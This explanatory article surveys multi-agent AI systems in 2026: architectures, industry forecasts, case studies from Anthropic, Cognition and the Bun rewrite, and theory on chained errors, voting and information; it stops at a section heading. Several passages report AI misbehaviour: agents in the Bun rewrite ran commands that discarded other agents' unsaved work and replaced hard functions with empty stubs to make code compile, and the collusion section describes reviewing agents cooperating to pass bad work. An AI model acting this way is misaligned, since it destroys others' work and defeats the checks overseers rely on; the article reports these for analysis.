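# Multi-agent AI systems in 2026 and their weaknesses

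## What a multi-agent AI system is

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that exchange messages or act on a shared environment. The agents may split a task, check one another's work, or interact while doing separate tasks for different people. Computer scientists have studied groups of software agents for decades, but each older agent could do only a narrow range of tasks. A chess program, for example, could not book a hotel. Current agents run on large language models, the general-purpose text models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can attempt almost any task that can be done on a computer. A group can be as small as two agents or very large. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

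### The loop inside one agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model plans a next step, calls a tool (a web search, a file editor, a program), observes the result, and plans again until the task is complete. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide commissioned by the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop. Under this definition, a program that sends text through a language model without such a loop is a workflow, however many model calls it contains. The guide calls the software that runs the loop the harness, and the software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold.

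Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*, which starts as the task description:

α(t) = π(h(t)),  o(t) = E(α(t)),  h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (α(t), o(t))

The decision function π, which in practice is the language model, uses the history to choose an action α. The environment E returns an observation *o*, and the harness appends the action and the observation to the history. For example, if the model searches for "pandas" and the result is "Found 5 files", both the search and the result are in the history before the model chooses its next action.

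The history cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. Developers measure this limit in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Subagents*, puts the usual upper limit at around 1,000,000 tokens and notes that models often score better on benchmarks below 200,000. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this decline as "context rot", in which the model recalls any one token less accurately as the number of tokens in the window grows. These limits are one of the main practical reasons for using more than one agent.

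### What changes with a second loop

Each agent in a multi-agent system has its own history, which the other agents can't read. What one agent has found reaches another only through a message or a change in the environment, such as an edited file. Reid and colleagues define a system as multi-agent when its agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions count as two agents, because each builds up its own context.

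A single agent can consult its own past without extra work, but agents in a group have to condense their findings into messages, which leave things out. Kim and colleagues call this the coordination tax. However, a group can explore several directions at once, each with a fresh context window.

Their formal definition has four parts, S = (A, E, C, Ω):

- A is the set of agents. With one member, S is a single-agent system; with two or more, it is a multi-agent system.
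- E is the environment that the agents share: files, websites, a game world.
- C is the communication topology, the list of who may send messages to whom.
- Ω is the orchestration policy. It fixes how the group combines its outputs, whether an orchestrator may overrule the other agents, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops.

The policy (Ω) does not have to be an agent. For example, a group that debates until it reaches consensus has a policy but no agent in charge. Separating the environment (E) from the communication links (C) matters because two agents with no link between them can still interfere with each other by editing the same file. Some developers deliberately have agents communicate through the environment. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists this approach, "shared state", as one of five common designs, for work in which agents build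 on each other's findings.

### Five architectures

Kim and colleagues vary C and Ω to get five architectures. The last column of the table shows the overhead they measured, which their formula defines as the extra turns a group takes relative to a single agent.

| Architecture | Who may message whom | What each agent reads | Who can catch an error | Extra turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | Nobody | The whole task and its whole history | The agent itself, at a later step | 0% |
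| Independent | Each agent to an aggregator | The task and its own history | The aggregator, if it compares answers | 58% |
| Centralized | Orchestrator with each subagent | Subagents: their own part. Orchestrator: the whole task and the reports | The orchestrator | 285% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | The task, its own history and all peers' messages | Any peer | 263% |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator with each subagent, plus some peer links | As in centralized, plus some peers' messages | The orchestrator or a linked peer | 515% |

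A single agent that misreads a figure at step 3 can reread the original page at step 20 because the page is still in its history. But the same model does the second reading, so it may repeat the mistake. Kim and colleagues count an agent that reviews its own work as a single agent because all the reasoning happens in one loop.

In Kim and colleagues' version of the independent architecture, the aggregator joins the agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the final output. They chose this design to isolate the effect of parallel work. A designer could add a vote, which would remove some errors but not those that most of the agents share.

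In a centralized system, an orchestrator divides the task, hands the parts to subagents and combines what they return. It reads every report before using it, which gives it a chance to catch a subagent's mistakes, but the system has no similar check on the orchestrator's own mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that subagents generally can't see the full task. A subagent that is given the wrong question will therefore answer that question, and may answer it well.

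In a decentralized group, several agents read every claim. The number of links grows quickly with group size. Three agents form 3 pairs and ten agents form 45, while an orchestrator with ten subagents needs only 10 links. No agent is responsible for the final check, and Reid and colleagues consider such groups highly prone to groupthink, in which agents repeat and reinforce one another's errors. A hybrid system adds some peer links to the centralized design. It can catch an error in two places but needs the most turns of any design, although the wait doesn't grow in proportion when turns run in parallel.

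Reid and colleagues also give an invented example of a simple chain, in which each agent passes its output to the next. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, and a planning agent schedules the factory to match. Only the first agent has the chart in its context, so the other two have nothing to check the number against.

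None of the five architectures is best in general. In Kim and colleagues' tests, multi-agent systems performed from 81 percent better than a single agent to 70 percent worse, depending on the task and the architecture.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a multi-agent system how the causes of the semiconductor shortage changed between 2021 and 2025. The system is centralized, with one orchestrator and three subagents, and works roughly like the one in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The token counts below are illustrative, but their scale is based on Anthropic's statement that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary that is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long.

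The orchestrator writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, so that the plan survives if the window overflows. It then writes three 300-token briefs, one each on the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, supply chains in 2025, and government policy between those years. According to Anthropic, a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Its engineers learned this when an early version told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent studied the 2021 car crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025.

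With good briefs, each subagent searches on its own, reads 40,000 tokens of web pages and returns a report of 1,500 tokens. The orchestrator reads the three reports and either orders another round or, if it has enough, writes the answer. In Anthropic's system, a separate citation agent then matches claims in the text to sources in the documents. This check can catch a claim that has no source, but it is much less likely to catch a fact missing from all the reports.

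| Tokens | Orchestrator and three subagents | One agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and plan | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Briefs (each written once, read once) | 1,800 | none |
| Web pages | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Reports (each written once, read once) | 9,000 | none |
| Final answer | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 134,800 | 124,000 |
| Largest single context | 41,800 | 124,000 |

The group uses about 9 percent more tokens, and no agent in it ever holds more than a third of the material. But the orchestrator writes its answer from 4,500 tokens of reports summarizing 120,000 tokens of pages, so more than 96 percent of what the group read never reaches it.

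A subagent can leave out a detail that turns out to matter. For example, a page about 2021 might mention in passing that one supplier planned to close a plant in 2025. The first subagent drops the line because 2025 is outside its brief, and the second never opens that page. A single agent would have had the line in its context when it got to 2025, though it might well have missed it among 124,000 tokens. Anthropic warns that an agent can lose details in the same way when it summarizes its own history to save space, because their importance may not become clear until much later.

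The token comparison also depends on how one counts. The table counts each token once for every context it enters, but a model processes its whole history again at every step. If each web page is 4,000 tokens long and an agent reads one page per step, the single agent reading thirty pages processes 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or 1.86 million tokens of page text. Three subagents reading ten pages each process 3 × 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 660,000. The group therefore costs far less, at least before caching, which lets a developer pay less than full price for repeated text.

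Anthropic reports that its agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so in practice a group costs nearly four times as much as a single agent. The example above holds the amount of reading fixed, but real systems run extra rounds and duplicate searches. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The token figures describe typical use rather than the same questions put to both systems, so some of the gap may come from multi-agent systems being given harder questions.

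### Agents as tools and agents as peers

In the worked example, the orchestrator uses the subagents only as tools. It calls them, waits, and gets text back, much as it would from a search engine. Willison gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. He asked it to change how his website displays edits. The main agent wrote a prompt for a subagent that listed four things to find, the folders to search and some keywords. A few seconds later, the subagent returned a summary with file names and line numbers, and the main agent could start editing. The subagent's searching took up none of the main agent's context.

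"Multi-agent" also covers systems of peer agents, which have their own instructions, often run for a long time, and have no fixed hierarchy between them. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose personnel, finance and IT departments each run an agent, and these agents have to coordinate when someone new is hired. Peer agents may also have different owners, as when a customer's agent deals with a shop's.

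Multi-agent systems differ in how much control the main agent keeps. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) ranks four designs on this basis, from a subagent used as a simple function call to agents that message each other directly. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes subagents, which report back to the agent that started them, from agent teams, whose members share a task list and write to each other. That distinction is becoming less sharp because some subagents can now exchange messages too.

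*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) finds that agents built on current models work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls, with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This is a developer's judgment, based mainly on its own Claude models, though it is somewhat easier to believe because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest.

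Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and startups, and found that by mid-2026 few organizations were deliberately connecting agents. The main exception was programming, where assistants start subagents to work in parallel. But they noted that different employees' agents may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A company can therefore end up with a group of peer agents that nobody planned.

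### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

When agents have their own goals, it helps to sort failures by how those goals relate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds.

**Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, meaning that they prefer exactly the same outcomes. Teammates who win or lose together meet this condition, but two runners who both want first prize don't, because each wants a different winner. Drivers, for example, can safely use either side of the road as long as they all pick the same one, and they miscoordinate if they don't. The subagents that duplicated each other's research on chips also miscoordinated.

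Hammond and colleagues tested the road example with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to give way to emergency vehicles by moving right, following US practice, and another to move left, following Indian practice. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. This shows that two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still block an ambulance, but the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the models are old and the setup makes failure likely.

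**Conflict** is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome where at least one party could do better without another doing worse. In their example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This helps the user if only one assistant does it, but if every assistant does, the restaurants look full and hardly anyone can get a table. The diners would all be better off with one booking each.

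**Collusion** is cooperation that people do not want. The standard case is firms agreeing to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Pricing programs can also end up keeping prices high without being told to, because it is profitable. When a developer has one agent review another's work as a safety check, the check only works if the two don't cooperate to get bad work through.

Hammond and colleagues expect better models to reduce miscoordination, since agents that communicate well can usually agree on a plan. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' goals, and a more capable agent may pursue a harmful goal more effectively.

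Some failures fit none of the three. The forecasting agent misread the bar chart and passed the mistake on, though it had no bad incentive and no disagreement with other agents. A hundred copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same moment without either cooperating or failing to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues treat this correlated failure as an effect of how similar the agents in a network are, whatever their goals.

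## Forecasts for 2026 and the reasons behind them

In late 2025, several companies that make software for AI agents predicted that agents working together would be the next stage of AI. Some meant teams of agents inside one company, and others meant agents with different owners that trade with one another.

In a collection of predictions from Microsoft Research, the research manager Saleema Amershi described a coming economy in which "autonomous agents collaborate, negotiate, and transact on behalf of people and organizations". She argued that markets now depend on people's limited attention and on platforms between buyers and sellers, and that agents dealing directly with each other could remove both bottlenecks. She set no date for this economy and promised only research for 2026. She noted that early trials in Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market, had revealed biases, manipulative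 tactics and coordination failures.

*The trends that will shape AI and tech in 2026*, Nicoud's article for IBM's own newsletter, reports a bolder forecast from Kate Blair of IBM Research, that 2026 should be the year multi-agent systems move into production. She said this depended on protocols, the shared formats that let agents call tools (Anthropic's MCP) or exchange messages with each other (Google's A2A). Blair leads two of IBM's agent software projects, so she was partly forecasting the success of her own work. Her colleague Gabe Goodhart made a narrower prediction, that small models would do much of the work and pass tasks to bigger ones when needed.

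The strongest claim came from AG2, which maintains a software library for building multi-agent systems. It predicted that the decisive shift in 2026 would be "operational systems of agents that can be coordinated, verified, and improved over time" rather than smarter models. AG2's business depends on companies wanting such systems, and its evidence is weak. It cites JPMorgan's rollout of agents to more than 30,000 employees as a sign that systems of agents are valuable, but the figure would be the same if each employee used a single agent. It also links to two essays by venture capital firms as outside support.

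Optimistic forecasts from people who build these systems are weak evidence. Builders may well see demand before anyone else does, but they would probably have made optimistic forecasts whether or not they saw it.

*Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025) collected forecasts from academics with less of a commercial stake in AI, the faculty at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. None of them predicted a rise of multi-agent systems. Their common theme was instead that people would turn from promoting AI to evaluating it. The law professor Julian Nyarko thought firms and courts would start to ask how well AI performs, on what tasks and at what risk. James Landay, a computer scientist, expected to hear about many failed AI projects, with productivity gains only in certain areas such as programming and call centers. The faculty have interests too. Erik Brynjolfsson,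 who predicted that careful measurement would replace arguments about AI's economic impact, directs a lab that does that kind of measurement.

### Anthropic's research system

The best-known evidence for multi-agent systems at the time was Anthropic's June 2025 account of the research system described in the worked example above. A group with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a score rising from 40 to about 76, but Anthropic doesn't give the actual scores. In one example, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the answers by splitting the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

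The account persuaded some skeptics, including Willison (2025), who had thought that one careful prompt to a good model could usually do the job. He said he was "sold" the day after the account came out.

However, Anthropic's own explanation of the gain makes it weaker evidence for using multiple agents. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens an agent used accounted for 80 percent of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95 percent. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

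If so, a single agent that used as much computation might do just as well. Anthropic would answer that a single agent often can't use that much before its context window fills up. That is plausible for long searches, but the 90.2 percent figure doesn't show it. Only a test that allows both sides the same amount of computation can separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of using more computation.

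The same account also counts against AG2's forecast that smarter models would matter less than coordination. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 gave a larger gain than doubling the older model's token budget.

Anthropic said the design makes economic sense only when the answer is worth a lot, because it uses so many tokens. It also advised against the design for tasks where the agents all need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work, including most coding.

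### Cognition's objection

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, advised developers against the whole approach in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published the day before Anthropic's account. His example is a system that has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands its task and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

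Giving both subagents the original request may not be enough. In a real product, the request has usually developed over a long conversation, and the orchestrator has already looked things up before dividing the task. Any detail from the conversation or those lookups may affect what the request means. Yan therefore argued that agents should share their full traces, the complete record of what each has done, and not just messages.

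Even this isn't enough if the subagents work at the same time, because neither can see what the other is drawing and they may choose clashing visual styles. Yan argues more generally that every action carries implicit decisions. An agent that writes a function also decides how to name things and how to handle odd inputs, and it rarely reports these choices because nobody asked about them.

Yan concluded that developers should default to one agent that does everything in order. For very long tasks, he suggested adding a model that compresses the agent's history into key details and decisions. He admitted that this is hard to get right.

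The objection rests on an invented example and Cognition's experience, not on a test. Yan gives one real precedent. In 2024, many coding products had a large model describe an edit and a small model make it, but the small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025, a single model usually did both. Cognition also had a commercial reason to argue for single agents, because it built Devin that way. It held the same position in September 2025. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which describes a session Yan took part in that month, compares handovers between agents to a game of telephone.

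The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic's subagents only read, and two agents that read the same web page can't interfere with each other. Yan objected to several agents writing parts of one product at once, but not to subagents that just answer a question for the main agent. Anthropic agreed that most coding was a poor fit for multi-agent systems.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) partly changed his mind in *Multi-Agents*. He now thinks a group can work well if only one agent writes and the others advise or criticize. Models had become better at condensing their context for others, and customers were pushing in this direction anyway. Use of Devin among Cognition's largest enterprise customers had grown about eightfold in six months, and some users had written scripts that let Devins manage other Devins.

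Cognition then built this into the product. A manager Devin can split a large job, start child Devins and coordinate them. The company ran into several problems:

- Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well.
- They assumed that their children could see what they could see.
- Children didn't pass on discoveries that would have changed their siblings' work.

Yan attributes the lack of messages to models not having trained in environments where agents had to write to each other. In 2025 he had guessed that agents would learn this skill without separate work as they got better at communicating with people. Instead, each of these problems took dedicated work, and Cognition hasn't fully solved them. He still calls unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction".

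### The reasons for using more than one agent

The forecasters' most basic argument for using several agents was that one agent can't hold everything in its context. That limit is real, but it doesn't by itself favor a group, because a single agent can also manage what is in its context. In the Microsoft Research predictions, Dasha Metropolitansky expected agents to handle far more information than fits in a single prompt. She proposed context engineering, which means choosing carefully what instructions, tools and memories the model sees at each step. A single agent can do this, and it can also work through a large job one file at a time, clearing its context in between.

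There is better evidence for the benefits of parallel search. Anthropic's orchestrator started three to five subagents at once, and each used three or more tools in parallel, which together cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. Some of that saving doesn't require multiple agents, because a single agent can also call several tools at the same time. The orchestrator also had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole system. Working in parallel saves little time when each step depends on the one before.

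Specialization is a weaker argument than it sounds. AG2 recommends coordinating "multiple specialized personas", but personas that all run on one model differ only in their instructions, tools and context. Yan calls it a gimmick to tell a model that it is a senior software engineer. Chris Hay of IBM, another forecaster Nicoud interviewed, argued that better reasoning had ended the era of single-purpose agents.

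A stronger version uses different models for different work. Cognition ran Claude and GPT models together in its product and sent each subtask, such as debugging or writing tests, to whichever model did it best. Yan reports gains in the trickiest cases, though he gives no figures.

Goodhart's version, in which a small model calls a bigger one for help, worked less well. Cognition paired SWE-1.5, its own fast and cheap model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when to call the larger model and what to ask it. Giving the larger model a full copy of SWE-1.5's context and a broad question such as "what should I do?" worked better. The pairing closed only a small part of the performance gap. A later model, SWE-1.6, did better, but Yan still calls the problem open.

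A second agent can also check the first one's work. Cognition has a separate agent review the code Devin writes before a person looks at it. The reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and about 58 percent of them are severe.

The review works best when the reviewer has none of Devin's context, the reverse of Yan's 2025 advice to share everything. Yan gives two explanations. One is context rot, because Devin may have worked for hours by then while the reviewer starts fresh. The other is that a reviewer without the user's instructions may question a mistake in them, such as a request for an insecure design. Devin, which has the instructions, then decides which of the reviewer's criticisms to act on.

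These figures don't include how many bugs the reviewer misses or how many of its reports are false alarms. They also don't show that a second agent is necessary, because Devin might find the same bugs if it cleared its context and reread its own code. Yan argues that two copies of a model are less biased toward each other than one person would be in both roles, and that any bias they share comes from training, which he assumes is of high quality. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a clean context won't help if training has left both copies unable to notice a certain kind of bug.

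The remaining reason is that if customers and shops both use agents, those agents will deal with each other, just as their owners do now. This holds even if groups of agents aren't better at anything. Amershi's forecast relies mainly on this reason, and so does AG2's idea of an "internet of agents" that find and pay one another. The reasoning is hard to dispute in the long run, but there was little sign of such dealings early in 2026. AG2 describes the network as rough and incomplete. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering dominated the use of agents in a study of Anthropic's data up to January 2026.

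### What happened in 2026

Developers did release more multi-agent products, including Devin's managers. Anthropic's Claude Code gained dynamic workflows, in which a scripted loop hands work to many agents and collects the results. Anthropic also began testing a way for its smaller models to consult its larger ones. Cognition plans to train its future models for this kind of exchange.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a large group of agents at work. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. The Zig version had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner ran about 50 dynamic workflows over 11 days in May, with around 64 Claude agents working at once at the peak. The work cost about $165,000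 at public prices, and he estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started the full run, and within about two minutes the agents were undoing each other's work. One ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in a shared folder, including other agents' changes, and another ran a command that deletes unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents across four copies of the code.

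For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewers looked for faults and another agent applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. They caught serious errors, including one that would have made the program free the same memory twice. But when Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He then told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

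The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, before Sumner merged it. But 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) got past both the reviewers and the tests. One was caused by a line that looked the same in both languages but that Rust skips in the finished program. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19 and that the new version also fixes 128 older bugs.

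This is consistent with Yan's argument, even though dozens of agents were writing at once. The Flappy Bird problem arises when agents have to make design decisions separately, and here the Zig code had already settled most of them. The tests then showed whether the result behaved the same way. Yan had similarly noted in April that other showpiece projects, including a web browser and a C compiler built by large numbers of agents, all had a simple way to check success, which most real software lacks.

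Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that was not yet public. Willison (2026) confirmed part of his account from outside the company by searching the Claude Code program on his own computer. He found the names of 563 Rust source files, which shows that Anthropic is shipping the new version. The cost and the three-engineer estimate are Sumner's own figures. He compares the agents with human engineers, so his account can't show whether 64 agents did better than 10 would have, or than one working for longer.

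The use of agents inside AI companies grew quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent runtime for every eight hours of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. More researchers were also running four or more agents at once, counting subagents. But runtime includes time when an agent makes no progress. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

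Anthropic published figures on its own use of agents in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at over 30,000. Both articles rely on the same company post, so they don't confirm each other. It is also unclear from the figure how many of these agents were working together. There could have been a few enormous teams or 30,000 agents working alone.

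The evidence from outside the laboratories is even vaguer. In a survey by Anthropic, 57 percent of organizations said they used agents for workflows with several stages, and 16 percent had workflows that spanned several teams, but a single agent can run such a workflow from start to finish. The forecasters were right that people would use many more agents in 2026, and at least some of those agents now work in groups. But none of these companies reports giving the same task and budget to a single agent, so their figures can't show that the groups did better.

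## What theory says about groups of agents

Even without a fair comparison between a group and a single agent, we can calculate how well a group would do if its agents made errors at a known rate, voted independently, or valued future profits to a known degree. The five results below are of this kind, and each depends on assumptions that real agents may not meet.

### Errors in a chain

Suppose a task has ten steps, an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

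The same formula gives much lower success rates for longer tasks. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Six Sigma Agent* to calculate that an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step completes a hundred-step task 36.6 percent of the time and a thousand-step task 0.004 percent of the time.

A second agent that checks every step helps a lot. If it catches 80 percent of the errors, gets them fixed and never rejects correct work, the error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the ten-step task succeeds 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). The success rate is still 90 percent even if the first agent redoes each rejected step with the usual 5 percent chance of error, as long as the new attempt is checked too.

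Checking early also saves work. Suppose a checker looks only at finished products, catches 80 percent of the bad ones and sends them back to the start. Success rises to 88 percent, but the agents do about 47 percent more work on average than with no checks. With a check at every step, they do about 4 percent more.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that the checker never rejects correct work. Suppose it rejects 5 percent of correct steps, and the first agent introduces an error in half of those when it tries to fix them. The error rate per step then rises to about 3.4 percent, and the whole task succeeds only 71 percent of the time.

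The formula applies equally to one agent doing ten steps and to ten agents doing one step each. But ten agents in a row need nine handovers, and each handover can go wrong too. If each one preserves everything important 98 percent of the time, the chance of success falls from 60 percent to 50 percent. However, each handover is also a natural place to check the work.

Real errors probably aren't independent, which can raise the completion rate for a chain of steps. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99 percent accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 91 percent. The average is still 95 percent, but the agent completes about 65 percent of tasks because its errors are concentrated in tasks it would have failed anyway. The formula also underestimates the completion rate when an agent notices and corrects an earlier mistake. The next section covers measurements of how errors grow in different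 architectures.

### Majority votes

Take a yes-or-no question and five agents, each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four agents are right. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70 to 84 percent, and accuracy would approach 100 percent with enough agents. Voting lowers accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right only 32 percent of the time.

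Suppose that in half of all cases the five agents share one answer, perhaps because they run on the same model. In those cases their vote is only as accurate as a single agent, so overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 77 percent. Adding agents improves accuracy only in the other half of cases, so even a million agents would reach only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 85 percent.

Shared answers matter most when a developer is aiming for very high reliability. Patel and colleagues at the agent software company Lyzr claim that agents with a 5 percent error rate can reach 3.4 failures per million by voting, with up to 13 agents on a contested question. But if the agents all shared one answer in 1 percent of cases, instead of answering independently, and that answer was wrong 5 percent of the time, there would be at least 500 failures per million however many agents voted.

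Patel and colleagues analyze correlated errors, but their main result assumes that errors are independent. They justify this assumption by giving each run its own random seed and sampling settings.

In practice, separate seeds aren't enough, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each agent is right 95 percent of the time on half of the questions and 45 percent on the other half, which still averages 70 percent. Even if the agents' errors on each question are independent, the majority is right almost every time on the easy half and only 41 percent of the time on the hard half. That also averages 70 percent, so voting doesn't improve accuracy.

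Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the other agents split among different wrong answers. This doesn't help if the agents all make the same mistake.

Agents can also talk before they vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a simple model of this. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, the round changes that share by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, so discussion helps only if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*).

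For example, if discussion corrects 20 percent of wrong agents and misleads 10 percent of right ones, the threshold is 0.2/0.3, or 67 percent. A group that starts with 70 percent of its agents right drops to 69 percent after one round and then drifts toward 67 percent, because it has more right agents to mislead than wrong ones to correct. The model treats *a* and *b* as constant, but a real agent is probably easier to sway when four others disagree with it than when one does.

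### The information argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should do at least as well as any group with the same thinking budget, if it uses its context perfectly. The thinking budget is the number of tokens spent on intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer.

Let Y be the correct answer, C the single agent's full context, and M the messages that agents in a group write from the material in C. Since M comes entirely from C, it can't contain anything about Y that C lacks. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

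I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Tran and Kiela extend the point to error rates. An agent that has C could write M itself and apply whatever method an orchestrator uses to get an answer from M, so it would be right equally often. The lowest achievable error rate with C therefore can't be higher than the lowest with M.

Suppose the context lists the prices of four parts, and the question is which part is cheapest. A subagent reports only that parts A and C are the two cheapest. The orchestrator has to guess between them and is right half the time. An agent with the price list could make the same guess, but it can do better by reading the prices.

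Real agents break the assumption of perfect context use, since models recall details less reliably as their context fills up. Tran and Kiela point out that the inequality compares M with the full context C, not with C̃, the degraded version that the agent can effectively use. If four subagents each read a quarter of a long document, their combined reports might preserve more than one agent would take in from the whole. In experiments, Tran and Kiela found that the group clearly outperformed the single agent only when they corrupted most of the text.

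The thinking budget is a weaker point in the argument, because it doesn't appear in the data processing inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains why that matters. An encrypted message contains the sender's plans, but a reader without enough computing power to decrypt it can't use them. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though it adds no information in the sense used in the inequality. A subagent that turns a messy log file into a clear table does something similar.

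Tran and Kiela could reply that a single agent can make the same table for about the same number of tokens, so it can still imitate the group within its budget. That seems right, but it only shows what the best possible single agent could do. A real model may answer too early or never make the table, and dividing the work may force it to make one.

The argument also assumes that everything the group knows is in C. This fails when the material is too big for one context window, or when agents belong to different owners who keep their data private. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a minimal example. Three agents each hold the result of a separate coin flip, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of the results give no information about the answer, but all three determine it, so the agents have to communicate or give their results to one agent.

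By contrast, if every agent has the same input, their messages can't add any information about the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that this doesn't prove that voting beats debate with the same amount of computation. Real models do better with more computation, and debate is one way to use it. In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that when group members hold private information, neither voting nor debate can be more informative than pooling everything the members know.

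*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits an orchestrator's chance of failing into V(H) + e(H), where H is the information the orchestrator has. V(H) is the failure rate of the best possible decision based on H, and e(H) is the added chance of failure from using H badly. Having another agent review the plan can reduce e(H), but only new information can reduce V(H).

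In one of their models, two service providers have to work in the same time slot. Suppose they share a free slot, but the reports only narrow it down to ten equally likely candidates. An orchestrator that can check only four of these against the original records can guess a fifth if those fail, so it succeeds at most half of the time. More thinking or debate about the same reports would not raise that limit. The model assumes that reports and records are accurate, so language models could do worse in practice.

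### High prices without an agreement

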